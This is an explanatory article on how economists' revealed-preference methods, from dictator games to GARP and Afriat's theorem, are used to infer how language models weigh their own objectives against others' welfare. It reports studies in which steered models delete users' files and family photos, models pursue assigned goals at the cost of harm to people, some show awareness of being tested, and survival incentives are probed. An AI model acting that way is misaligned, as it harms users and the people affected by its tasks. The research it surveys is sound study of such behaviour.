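# Inferring from an AI System's Choices How It Weighs Its Own Objectives Against Others' Welfare

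## How choices can reveal concern for others

Economists commonly measure how much one person cares about another by giving the person something to divide and recording how they divide it. In the simplest version, the dictator game, one player (the dictator) splits a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Since 2023, researchers have given this game and more complex related games to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out how the models weigh their own gains against the welfare of others. The game takes only a few lines of text to run on a model, but the results are much harder to interpret.

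Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran a typical version of the dictator game. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, that it was a decision maker paired with another player and that its role was to divide 100 dollars. The model had to reply with the whole number of dollars it would give the other player, and it would keep the rest. It gave away 46.4 dollars on average, and language models usually split the money evenly or nearly evenly. People give about 28 percent on average, but *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that their donations peak at nothing and at half.

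So a model has 100 dollars and gives away half. What follows?

When a model gives money away in the dictator game, the standard interpretation is that it cares about the other player. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality, because the recipient cannot retaliate and a dictator with purely financial motives would therefore give nothing. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous offer may be merely prudent. The dictator game rules out that explanation by removing the threat of rejection, but a single even split is still consistent with several others.

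### What an even split leaves open

A chooser that dislikes unequal payoffs (inequality aversion) gives 50 to make them equal. A chooser that wants to maximize the total may also give 50, because every split adds up to 100. Among people, the equal split is a social norm, and on one theory dictators feel psychological discomfort when they depart from it, which grows with the size of the departure and with how much they mind breaking rules. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing could reproduce this norm with no regard for the recipient. The money may also mean nothing to the model, in which case 50 is just the obvious answer to a prompt for a number between 0 and 100.

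In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game on eight models and reached a similar list of explanations: biases from training, the absence of any self-interest to overcome, and fairness as a safe answer. They call these explanations difficult to isolate, which is certainly true with a plain dictator game.

Changing the price of giving helps. Suppose the other player receives *m* dollars for every dollar the dictator gives up. Zhang and colleagues tried this too, with *m* set at 0.25 and at 4. Simple arithmetic then tells how many of the 100 dollars a chooser would give up under each rule:

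| Rule | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the two payoffs equal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Make the total as large as possible | 0 | any amount | 100 |
| Give half, whatever the price | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The middle column, the ordinary dictator game, is the least informative because only the outer columns distinguish between the rules.

Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, applied this idea to two of OpenAI's models. Earlier researchers had seen ChatGPT-3.5 give away half and called it fairness. After varying the price of giving, Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that the half was a focal point, a number that attracts answers only because it stands out. For the newer ChatGPT-4o, altruism explained the choices better than inequality aversion did. Two models can thus give similar answers in the plain game for different reasons.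 However, changing the price cannot distinguish a model that has absorbed a norm of sharing from one that types 50 because nothing is at stake, so the bottom row of the table covers both.

The Llama model's choices in a trust game give reason for caution. In this game, each dollar sent triples on its way to the other player, who may send some of it back. The model sent only 16.4 percent of its money on average. If it valued the other player's dollars nearly as highly as its own, it should have sent more than in the dictator game. A rule of equal payoffs comes closer, predicting 25 percent if nothing comes back, but the comparison is unclear because the amount sent may also depend on how much the model expects to get back.

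### Preferences, utility and the welfare weight

A *revealed preference* is a ranking of outcomes that an observer infers from an agent's choices. A *stated preference* is what the agent says it values, or says it would choose, when asked directly. For people, the two usually come from different sources, such as purchases and questionnaires. A language model expresses both as text, so the difference lies in whether the prompt requires it to choose among options or asks what it values. Researchers treat the amount a model allocates in a dictator game as a choice, even though usually nobody receives any money.

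The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Nineteenth-century economists had mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). The proposal was influential, but most economists kept a psychological notion of preference. Samuelson's definition is attractive for studying AI systems because it lets a researcher describe how a system chooses without first settling whether it has a mind.

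A *utility function* here is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. It summarises the agent's choices and doesn't measure feelings. Some sets of choices have no utility function. For example, none fits an agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

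The simplest utility function that includes another party is

utility = own payoff + *w* × other party's payoff

where own payoff means whatever the test counts as a gain to the chooser, and *w* is the *welfare weight*: how much a unit of the other party's payoff counts relative to a unit of the chooser's own. At *w* = 0 the other party does not matter. At *w* = 1 both count equally, and with a negative *w* the chooser would pay to do harm.

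*General Social Agents* (2025) discusses a choice that the economists Charness and Rabin gave to people in 2002. The dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave the other player 700. If *w* is the weight the dictator gives to the other player's payoff, the first option is worth 600 + 400*w* and the second 300 + 700*w*, so the second is better only if *w* is greater than 1. A dictator who takes the 600 therefore reveals only that *w* is at most 1, which means it could be 0.9, 0 or negative.

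Testing more prices narrows the range of possible weights. When each dollar given up brings the other player *m* dollars, giving raises the chooser's utility only if *w* exceeds 1/*m*. A chooser that gives when *m* is 4 and keeps when *m* is 1 has a weight between 0.25 and 1, and intermediate prices would narrow the range further.

Under the same formula, an even split is never the single best choice in the game at the start. With *m* = 1, the formula predicts that the dictator gives nothing if *w* is below 1 and everything if *w* is above 1. If *w* is exactly 1, all splits tie. Explaining an even split with a utility function requires adding something to the formula, such as a penalty for unequal payoffs or diminishing returns to money, but the even split does not show what to add.

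### A language model as a chooser

A human subject makes a choice once and remembers it. A language model differs in four ways that affect how to interpret its answers.

It produces text by sampling. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number), turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

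P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*)

where *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting for how random the draw is. Say the score of "50" is 2 points above the score of "0" and no other answer has a chance. At temperature 1 the model answers 50 about 88 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 98 percent, and at temperature 2 it is 73 percent. The scores are the same throughout. A model that always gives the same answer may thus be one whose operator has turned the temperature down, and its constancy says little about how strongly the scores favour that answer. Buchanan and Foster point out that the rule has exactly the form of the logit choice model, which economists have long used for people who pick better options more often but not always. With people the economist has to estimate the scores. With an open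 model anyone can read them.

Each conversation also starts afresh, so the model can't see its earlier choices unless someone pastes them into the prompt. Without them, it can't learn from those choices or try to stay consistent with them. Einwiller and colleagues used ten wordings of the game and ran each ten times at temperature 1.0, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. These answers are repeated samples from one system and should not be treated as answers from 100 subjects. Zhang and colleagues instead took the ten most likely next tokens, kept the valid amounts and averaged them by probability. Their figure of 46.4 is such an average, so it could come from a model that nearly always says 50 and occasionally says something much lower.

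The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model gives. Zhang and colleagues added one word to their prompt, telling the model it was "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". (An instruction like this, which tells a model what kind of agent to be or what to care about, is called a *persona prompt*.) The model gave 46.4 percent with no persona, 49.1 percent with the generous one and 22.1 percent with the selfish one, so "selfish" roughly halved its giving and "generous" raised it only slightly. Smaller changes can matter too. Einwiller and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency.

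The last difference is *post-training*, in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to behave as an assistant that is helpful, polite and, very often, even-handed. This training can shape choices directly. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards attitudes to financial risk that they had fixed in advance, and its choices then closely matched those targets. They studied risk rather than generosity, but there is no obvious reason why a welfare weight should be harder to train into a model. An even split may therefore be better evidence of what a developer rewarded than of anything one would call the model's own.

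### Why the answer matters

How a model weighs its own objectives against others' welfare matters because people have begun to hand real allocation decisions to these systems. Buchanan and Foster mention models that negotiate for a client, process the information used in lending decisions and advise households on saving. The person delegating cannot specify in advance how to settle every tradeoff, so the model's defaults settle those the instructions leave open. A negotiating agent that splits the difference by default gives away its client's money. An agent that puts no weight on third parties' welfare may serve its client well while harming everyone else. When many people use the same model in the same market, its defaults can shape how that market distributes resources.

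How well experiments can warn of problems in the way an AI system weighs its own objectives against others' welfare depends partly on whether an observer can tell from its choices if it is equalising payoffs, maximising the total or reciting a convention. There is a fair chance of this if the experiments sufficiently vary how much the system must give up to benefit others.

To say that a stable utility function underlies the choices is a much stronger claim. It requires that the choices never contradict each other in a cycle, a condition economists call the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). It also requires that the fitted weight stay the same when the wording changes but the payoffs do not, and the Bitcoin result is a reason not to assume this. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still have no stable preference, because no amount of reasoning supplies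 a correct answer when two goals conflict.

A model may respond, when asked, that everyone's interests count equally, and then divide resources as if they did not. A user who wants to know what the system will do with a real budget then has to decide whether to rely on its statements or its choices, and both may be poor guides.

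## What an AI system's own objective can be in such a test

A person who keeps 50 dollars in a dictator game can spend them. A language model that keeps 50 dollars has only printed a number. The formula for the welfare weight takes for granted that the chooser wants its own payoff, and with a model a researcher has to establish this first. To see why, give the own payoff a coefficient too:

utility = *a* × own payoff + *b* × other party's payoff

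The welfare weight *w* is *b*/*a*, so it is undefined if *a* is zero. Suppose a model can take an extra 10 dollars for itself with nothing else changing. Under the logit choice model, it takes the money practically every time if *a* is 1, but only 52.5 percent of the time if *a* is 0.01. A model with *a* and *b* both at 0.01 has the same welfare weight as one with both at 1, although neither payoff has much influence on its choices.

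Anything proposed as the system's own payoff should therefore pass two checks. The system should take more of it when it can do so without giving anything up, and it should sacrifice something else for it more often as the amount offered grows. A control also has to show that the system is choosing based on the payoff itself and not some other feature of the prompt, which is hard to show for most candidates.

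### Money and points

Hypothetical money does have some influence on models' choices. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that masking the social context of dictator-style games shifts models away from their usual even splits and towards whatever pays most. But a model can also pick the larger number as it would in a textbook exercise, without having any use for the money. Money would be a better candidate for a model's own objective if it bought something the model also chooses in other tests. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung partly did this in 2025 by attaching costs in coins to the topics a model could choose.

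Points are a weaker candidate for the model's own objective, because the prompt usually tells the model to collect them. A model that takes three points over two is then following an instruction. To test whether points are an objective of its own, a researcher would remove the instruction and see whether the model still takes three over two.

### Pain and pleasure

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed their design from animal research. If an animal tolerates more cold to reach better food, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it feels pleasure and pain. The researchers asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3, and told them they would receive that many points and should aim for as many as possible. According to the prompt, picking 3 would also bring momentary pain, either rated from 1 to 10 or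 described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a companion experiment, picking 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

All nine models picked 3 every time when the prompt included no pain or pleasure. With pain on the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly picked 3 while the pain was mild and mostly stopped once it passed a threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06, so odds of ten to one would drop to 0.6 to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity but tended to put points ahead of pleasure at any intensity. Some of the curves are odd. For example, when the prompt described the pain in words, Command R+ went back to picking 3 at "excruciating".

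These choices pass the second check for at least some models from 2024. Avoiding the pain always meant giving up one point, so the threshold shows how intense the described pain must be before a model gives up a point to avoid it. However, nothing happened to a model that picked 3. The researchers had no way to cause the feeling described in the prompt, so the experiment measures how a model handles a description of pain. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models may represent in detail how pain and pleasure motivate behavior, and they deny that the game is a litmus test for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

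Going further requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether it acts to undo the change. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tried this in *The Pain Axis*. They compared the internal activations of 25 open models on sentences about pain with those on control sentences about topics such as fear, anger and bodily sensation, and took the difference as a "pain direction". Adding this direction to a model's activations while it runs (steering) makes it write about worthlessness and failure, even after a neutral prompt.

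They then fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to stop the models from answering that an AI feels no pain, and gave them a choice of two buttons. In the main comparisons, one button "relieves your pain", often at someone's expense, and the other flips a switch connected to nothing. In one arm the relief button turned the steering off, and in another it secretly did nothing. A third arm replaced the pain direction with a random direction of the same strength, and a fourth used no steering. The table gives the percentage of first choices that went to the relief button in the two larger models.

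| What relief also does | Model | Pain direction | Random direction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 32B | 55.7 | 80.7 | 86.4 |
| Deletes the user's files | 32B | 30.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Deletes the user's poems and family photos | 32B | 54.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| Nothing else | 72B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 100.0 |
| Deletes the user's files | 72B | 56.1 | 28.1 | 0.2 |
| Deletes the user's poems and family photos | 72B | 70.8 | 32.9 | 0.0 |

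The October 2026 revision of the paper rejects the reading that the model is in pain and destroys a user's data to make it stop, though that was an easy conclusion to draw from the deletion rows when the paper first appeared in September 2026. When relief comes with no downside, both models press the button less often under the pain direction than with no steering. The steered 32B model also pressed the button without being offered relief. When the label mentioned only the deletion of the poems and photos, it pressed 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent under a random direction and 0 percent with no steering. Given a choice between deleting the photos and deleting the user's spam folder, it deleted the photos 94 percent of the time.

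Steered models pressed the same button again far more often when it had failed to stop the steering, which looked like a search for relief. But in the 32B model the gap was 58 points under the pain direction and 52 under a random one, so it depends on whether steering is on and has little to do with pain. The deletions don't show a preference for harm either. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one in both answers on 52 percent of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the avoidance of harm. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, independently found similar deletions, with and without the fine-tuning. Under the pain direction, the 32B model deleted the photos instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials. The effect on users' data therefore looks real, at least under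 artificial steering, but the models do not treat relief as a payoff.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, got better results with a more general direction, built from passages about good and bad states of mind. They steered models along it during turns about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked each model which zone it would continue in. The steering influenced the choice in five of seven models, even when all the visible text was identical. One model, OLMo-2-32B, also used a tool to remove negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger and more often than it removed random directions. In a similar test of the pain direction by Tagliabue and colleagues, the same model used the tool on only 2 to 5 percent of turns, less often than under random directions.

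Removing a bad state more often when it is stronger is about what one would expect if escaping it were a gain. But the zone choices raise doubt about whether the gain is the model's own, because passages describing another person's visit to the zone affected its choices about as much. The model seems to treat the bad state as a fact about the zone, much like a bad restaurant review, rather than as something it experienced itself. This doubt doesn't apply to the removal result, but that result comes from a single model.

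### Success at an assigned task

A deployed system usually already has an objective, the job in its prompt. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) makes such jobs conflict with people's safety. For example, a model managing a farm has to raise crop yields, and can either do so in a way that injures some workers or protect them and miss its target. The scenarios vary the business benefit (10 or 50 percent) and the extent of the harm (5 or 15 percent). In a parallel control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage.

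The control keeps the goal but replaces harm to people with damage to objects. It is needed because a model that always takes the safe option may give people's welfare a high weight, give the goal no weight, or avoid any option that mentions damage. If the model gives up its target to protect workers but not to protect chairs, it is responding to the workers. If it gives up the target for both, its choices are little evidence of how it weighs people's welfare, and the control doesn't show whether it is indifferent to the goal or averse to all damage.

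The results below are percentages of scenarios, for models from 2025. The first column may include a few refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures.

| Model | Chose the goal when people were harmed | Chose the goal when objects were harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 93 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44 | 85 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 13 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 13 |

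Claude Sonnet 4 appears to have by far the highest regard for people in the first column, but it also sacrificed its target to protect furniture about 87 percent of the time. The presence of people reduced how often it chose the goal by only 9 points, compared with 41 for GPT-4o. Part of the difference arises because Claude Sonnet 4 chose the goal only 13 percent of the time when furniture was at risk, which left little room for a drop. Even on a log-odds scale, which allows for this, GPT-4o shows the largest shift in the table and Claude Sonnet 4 the smallest. This doesn't make GPT-4o the safer manager, because it still hurt people in more than half of the scenarios. It did not overlook the harm, since the models' answers broadly agreed with human ratings when Simhi and colleagues asked them which option was more harmful.

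GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the Qwen models seem to treat success as a gain, since they chose the harmful option more often when the benefit was larger. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the size of the benefit made little difference. The prompt also strongly affects how much the goal counts. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else matters, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of avoiding harm to people fell from 56 percent to below 1 percent. Any weight fitted to such choices therefore describes the model and its prompt together.

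Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to measuring the gain directly. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe to commit, and turned the answers into one scale of importance for 14 goals and one of severity for 18 harms. They then set each goal against each harm, in 252 conflicts, and modelled the log-odds of choosing harm as

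log-odds of harm = *α* + *β*₁ × goal importance − *β*₂ × harm severity

This rule explained 56 percent of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it, compared with 23 percent for the goal alone and 30 percent for the harm alone. The model was more inclined to cause harm when the goal was more important and less inclined when the harm was more severe, as expected if it weighs one against the other. But an important goal does not necessarily benefit the model itself. It may be important because people depend on it, in which case the model is weighing some people's welfare against that of others.

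### Continued operation

Some ManagerBench scenarios also threaten the model with termination or offer it a backup. These incentives are tied to the same option as business success, and Simhi and colleagues did not test the components separately because of the cost. The results therefore can't show that survival itself matters to a model.

A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. To show that the system values running for its own sake, a test would have to offer a replacement that does the job equally well and check whether the system still gives something up to stay on.

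In the button experiment, the 32B Qwen model without steering chose to delete its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) rather than do nothing in 5 percent of trials. It chose to delete another model's weights or the user's photos in 0 percent. A general avoidance of destruction explains all three figures better than self-preservation does. When helping the user meant losing its own access to tools, the same model helped 65 percent of the time.

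In 2025, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck directly tested how models trade off points against survival. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes their game as one in which a model that earns the maximum number of points incurs a penalty such as shutdown. According to Berg and Kaiser, the models showed some graded preferences over such outcomes, but the preferences were often incoherent.

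### The interests of the user

When an agent books a hotel or negotiates for a client, the client's payoff is the natural candidate for the agent's own payoff. The agent should then make the tradeoffs its client would make, and these should differ from client to client.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) measures an AI agent's match rate, which is how often its choices agree with those of the person it acts for. Agents that saw some of the person's earlier choices matched better, on average, than agents that received the person's preferences in words. Two well-chosen questions were enough to equal the match rate from the verbal description. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's willingness to pay from subjective choices of the sort a travel assistant makes. If a model paid the same premium for every traveller,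 whatever it knew about them, the premium would reflect the model's default rather than the traveller's interest.

The user's gain can thus enter the formula as either the agent's own payoff or the other party's welfare. In the button experiment, the user is the other party. In a negotiation, the user's gain is the agent's own payoff and the other party is whoever the agent is negotiating with, so a low welfare weight may simply reflect loyalty to the user. Welfare weights from the two tests are not comparable, even for the same model.

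### What counts as others' welfare

The other side of the formula also has problems, starting with the difference between payoff and welfare. Fifty dollars can matter much more to a poor recipient than to a rich one. Suppose a model gives each unit of the recipient's welfare a weight of *c* and assumes that a dollar brings the recipient *d* units. The weight per dollar that a researcher infers from its choices is then *w* = *c* × *d*. A *w* of 0.5 fits both *c* = 0.5 with *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.25 with *d* = 2. A researcher can't separate the model's concern for the recipient from its assumptions about need unless the prompt specifies the recipient's circumstances.

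The recipient in such a test is usually "another player" with no income or history, and the model has to fill in the rest. The victims in ManagerBench are also imaginary, but it does better because it describes injuries, evictions, job losses and bouts of depression, and because 25 human annotators helped check that people see the harmful options as harmful.

The kind of recipient named in the prompt also matters. How much a model gives to a charity depends on how well it thinks the charity spends money, so a small gift doesn't necessarily mean the model cares little about the people the charity serves. If the recipient is another AI, every question about the model's own payoff also applies to the recipient. The other AI has no use for the money either, and whether it has any welfare is unsettled. If the recipient is a copy of the same model, it's unclear whether the copy counts as another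 party.

### Whether a tradeoff needs a real stake

One could object that a model's choices in these tests reveal no tradeoff, because the model loses nothing. When a person gives away 50 dollars, the gift is informative because it leaves them 50 dollars poorer. Wang and colleagues make a version of this argument against an earlier study that presented choices in hypothetical trolley dilemmas as revealed preferences. They argue that choices reveal preferences only if the chooser faces the consequences. By that standard, the dictator games, the promised pain and ManagerBench all collect stated preferences in the form of a choice.

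Their own remedy is to make the model do the work it picks. They offered 20 models a shorter or a longer version of the same task. The models generally picked the shorter version more often for dull work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The choice now has a consequence, but it is still unclear whether doing eighty temperature conversions burdens a model more than doing ten. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also gives some evidence against treating preferred outcomes as incentives. It reports that they do not make models work better, whereas plain instructions to try hard do.

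The reply to this objection is that the stake doesn't have to be the model's own, because its choices show a decision rule that will affect real money or real people once someone connects the model to them. Jaipersaud and Creager tested one step in this argument. They inserted a one-letter choice into the transcript as if Qwen2.5-32B had made it, then asked the model to act through a tool. The model took the harmful action 98 percent of the time when the inserted choice was to cause harm, and about 3 percent of the time when it was to refuse. The tools were simulated, but the same command would do real damage in a live system.

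This reply is convincing about harm to others if the rule stays the same outside the test, but it may not. Simhi and colleagues noticed that some responses showed awareness of being in a test, and Jaipersaud and Creager found that the rate of harmful actions changed a great deal with the setting. The objection still applies to the welfare weight itself, because a model can respond strongly to harm to others, with a large *b*, while nothing in the test counts as a gain to it. Its choices may then be a good guide to how it will treat people, but they do not show that it would give up anything of its own for them.

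## Testing whether choices fit one utility function

A welfare weight can describe a set of choices only if the tradeoffs in those choices are consistent with one another. Economists can test this without any theory of what the chooser wants, because they need to know only what it picked each time and what else it could have picked. The test can therefore show whether a language model divides points as something with a use for them might, but not whether the model has any use for them.

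In each of two budgets, the chooser has 60 tokens and can keep each one or pass it to the other party. In budget 1, a kept token is worth 1 point to the chooser and a passed token is worth 2 points to the other party. In budget 2, a kept token is worth 2 points and a passed token 1. Suppose the chooser keeps 50 tokens in budget 1, so it gets 50 points and the other party gets 20, written (50, 20). In budget 2 it keeps 10, which gives (20, 50).

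This looks odd, since the chooser was stingy when giving was cheap and generous when giving was expensive. To see that it is also a contradiction, work out what each pair of payoffs (a bundle) would have cost in the other budget:

| Bundle (own points, other's points) | Tokens needed in budget 1 | Tokens needed in budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 20) | 60 (chosen) | 45 |
| (20, 50) | 45 | 60 (chosen) |

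In budget 1 the chooser could have had (20, 50) and kept the 15 leftover tokens, for a total of (35, 50). It took (50, 20) instead. If it likes having more points, it must rank (50, 20) above (20, 50). In budget 2 it could have had (50, 20) with 15 tokens to spare, but it took (20, 50), so it must also rank (20, 50) above (50, 20), and no utility function can represent both rankings.

A bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the chooser picked it when the other was affordable, and *strictly* so if the other would have left tokens unspent. These comparisons can form chains. If the chooser picks A when B was affordable, and later picks B when C was affordable, then A is *indirectly* revealed preferred to C, even if C was unaffordable when it picked A. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, then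 B is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to A.

The chains matter only when there are three or more payoffs, such as when there is a second recipient. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) cites a 1958 result that with two goods, any violation of GARP includes a pair of choices that contradict each other, like the pair in the table.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains it. Increasing means more points are better, and concave means, roughly, that extra points bring diminishing returns.

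The proof turns the search for a function into a search for a few numbers. Let *u*ₜ be the utility of the bundle chosen in budget *t*, and let λₜ, which must be positive, be the value of one more token there. A suitable function exists if some set of numbers satisfies, for every pair of budgets *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* in budget *t* − cost of bundle *t* in budget *t*)

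In the example, each bundle costs 45 tokens in the budget where the chooser passed it up and 60 in the budget where the chooser picked it, so the difference in brackets is −15 both times. The two conditions are *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −15λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −15λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −15(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. A computer can run the same check on hundreds of budgets.

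Without the theorem, the claim that an agent acts "as if it maximised a utility function" would be empty, because any choice is a maximum of a function that gives every bundle the same number. Requiring the function to increase rules this out, and GARP captures everything that requirement implies for a finite set of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a model that passes GARP cannot fail any further test of this kind of rationality on the same data. The paper also stresses the practical advantage that nobody has to supply right answers or human ratings.

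Passing the test shows that at least one utility function fits the choices, but usually many do. For example, a chooser that keeps all 60 tokens in both budgets satisfies GARP, and its choices fit any welfare weight up to 0.5.

The test also assumes that one chooser with one set of preferences made all the choices. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that a violation by a person can be read as an error or as a change in preferences between choices. Under mild conditions, the two can't be distinguished from choices alone. With a language model, it isn't obvious what should count as one chooser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that researchers treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle, which fits the theory only loosely. Andrews advises fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency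 only within it. The role itself may affect the result. He cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

### Grading a contradiction

GARP is pass or fail, so a slip of one token counts the same as a complete reversal. The usual way to grade violations is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also due to Afriat. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, a chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost no more than *e* times the budget. Lowering *e* first discards comparisons with bundles that cost nearly the whole budget. The CCEI is the highest *e* at which no violation remains.

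In the example, the rejected bundle cost 45 of 60 tokens both times. At *e* = 0.9 the limit is 54 tokens, so both comparisons still count and the contradiction stands. At *e* = 0.75 the limit is 45 tokens, and neither rejected bundle costs strictly less than that. The contradiction therefore disappears at 0.75, but it returns at any higher *e*, so the CCEI is 45/60 = 0.75. Loosely, the chooser behaved as if it was willing to waste a quarter of its budget.

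The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a chooser that contradicts itself once in 25 budgets can score the same as one that does so throughout. The Houtman-Maks index instead measures the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other.

The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose the chooser takes (50, 20) in budget 1 as before but (40, 40) in budget 2. The second bundle costs exactly 60 tokens in budget 1, so the chooser could have had it there, and (50, 20) costs only 45 in budget 2. These choices violate GARP, but lowering *e* by any amount removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties essentially never occur if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser always spends the whole budget.

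### How easily a random chooser passes

A pass is informative only if a chooser without preferences would probably have failed. In the two-budget example, such a chooser would probably pass. Its choices contradict each other only if it keeps at least 40 of the 60 tokens in budget 1 and at most 20 in budget 2. If it picks how many tokens to keep at random, it does each of these a third of the time, so it fails only 1 time in 9.

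In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating many random choosers on the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP. A test with only two budgets has little power. If the budgets never cross, the test has no power, however many there are. In the ordinary dictator game, for example, nobody who divides 100 dollars and then 200 can violate GARP, because every split of the 200 was out of reach the first time. Playing the same game twice doesn't help either. A model that gives 50 dollars once and 10 the next time has picked two bundles with the same total cost, and GARP allows it to be indifferent between them.

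The test is better at detecting random choices when the budgets cross and there are many of them. Twenty-five budgets form 300 pairs, each of which gives a random chooser a chance to violate GARP. Adding recipients, and so goods, without adding budgets makes the test weaker. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that when the number of budgets is fixed and the number of goods grows, the share of random choices that violate GARP becomes exponentially small. This happens because random spending over many goods is nearly always spread thin, and a violation requires spending to lean towards particular goods. Andrews hopes that GARP will be a more demanding test of language models in settings with more than the usual two goods. If so, the number of budgets has to grow too, which is practical with a model because it doesn't get tired.

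Even a powerful test can fail to detect that a chooser is following a simple rule. Suppose a script always prints "30", keeping 30 tokens and passing 30 whatever the prices. It gets (30, 60) in budget 1 and (60, 30) in budget 2. Each of these outcomes would cost 75 tokens in the other budget, so neither was available when the script picked the other, and the two choices are consistent. The rule would satisfy GARP on any number of budgets, because dividing tokens equally maximises own payoff × other party's payoff at any prices.

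Researchers sometimes also check that the chooser buys less of whatever becomes more expensive. The 30/30 rule passes this check perfectly too, because if passed tokens halve in value, the other party automatically gets half as many points. A high score is therefore no evidence that a system has compared the options, let alone deliberated about them. Because the rule always keeps the same number of tokens, looking at the tokens as well as the scores can help identify it.

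### GPT-3.5 on 25 budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) was the first study to run this test on a language model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, had 100 points to divide between two goods at randomly drawn prices, 25 times in a row. In the social version, one good was a payment to the decision maker and the other a payment to a randomly matched person. The other three versions concerned risky assets, money now or in a month, and meat or tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each version 100 times at temperature 0 and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

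| Version | Runs with no violation (of 100) | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The budgets were a strong test of consistency, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. So GPT-3.5 was not choosing at random, and its choices were slightly more consistent than people's. It violated GARP most often in the social version, although the violations were small.

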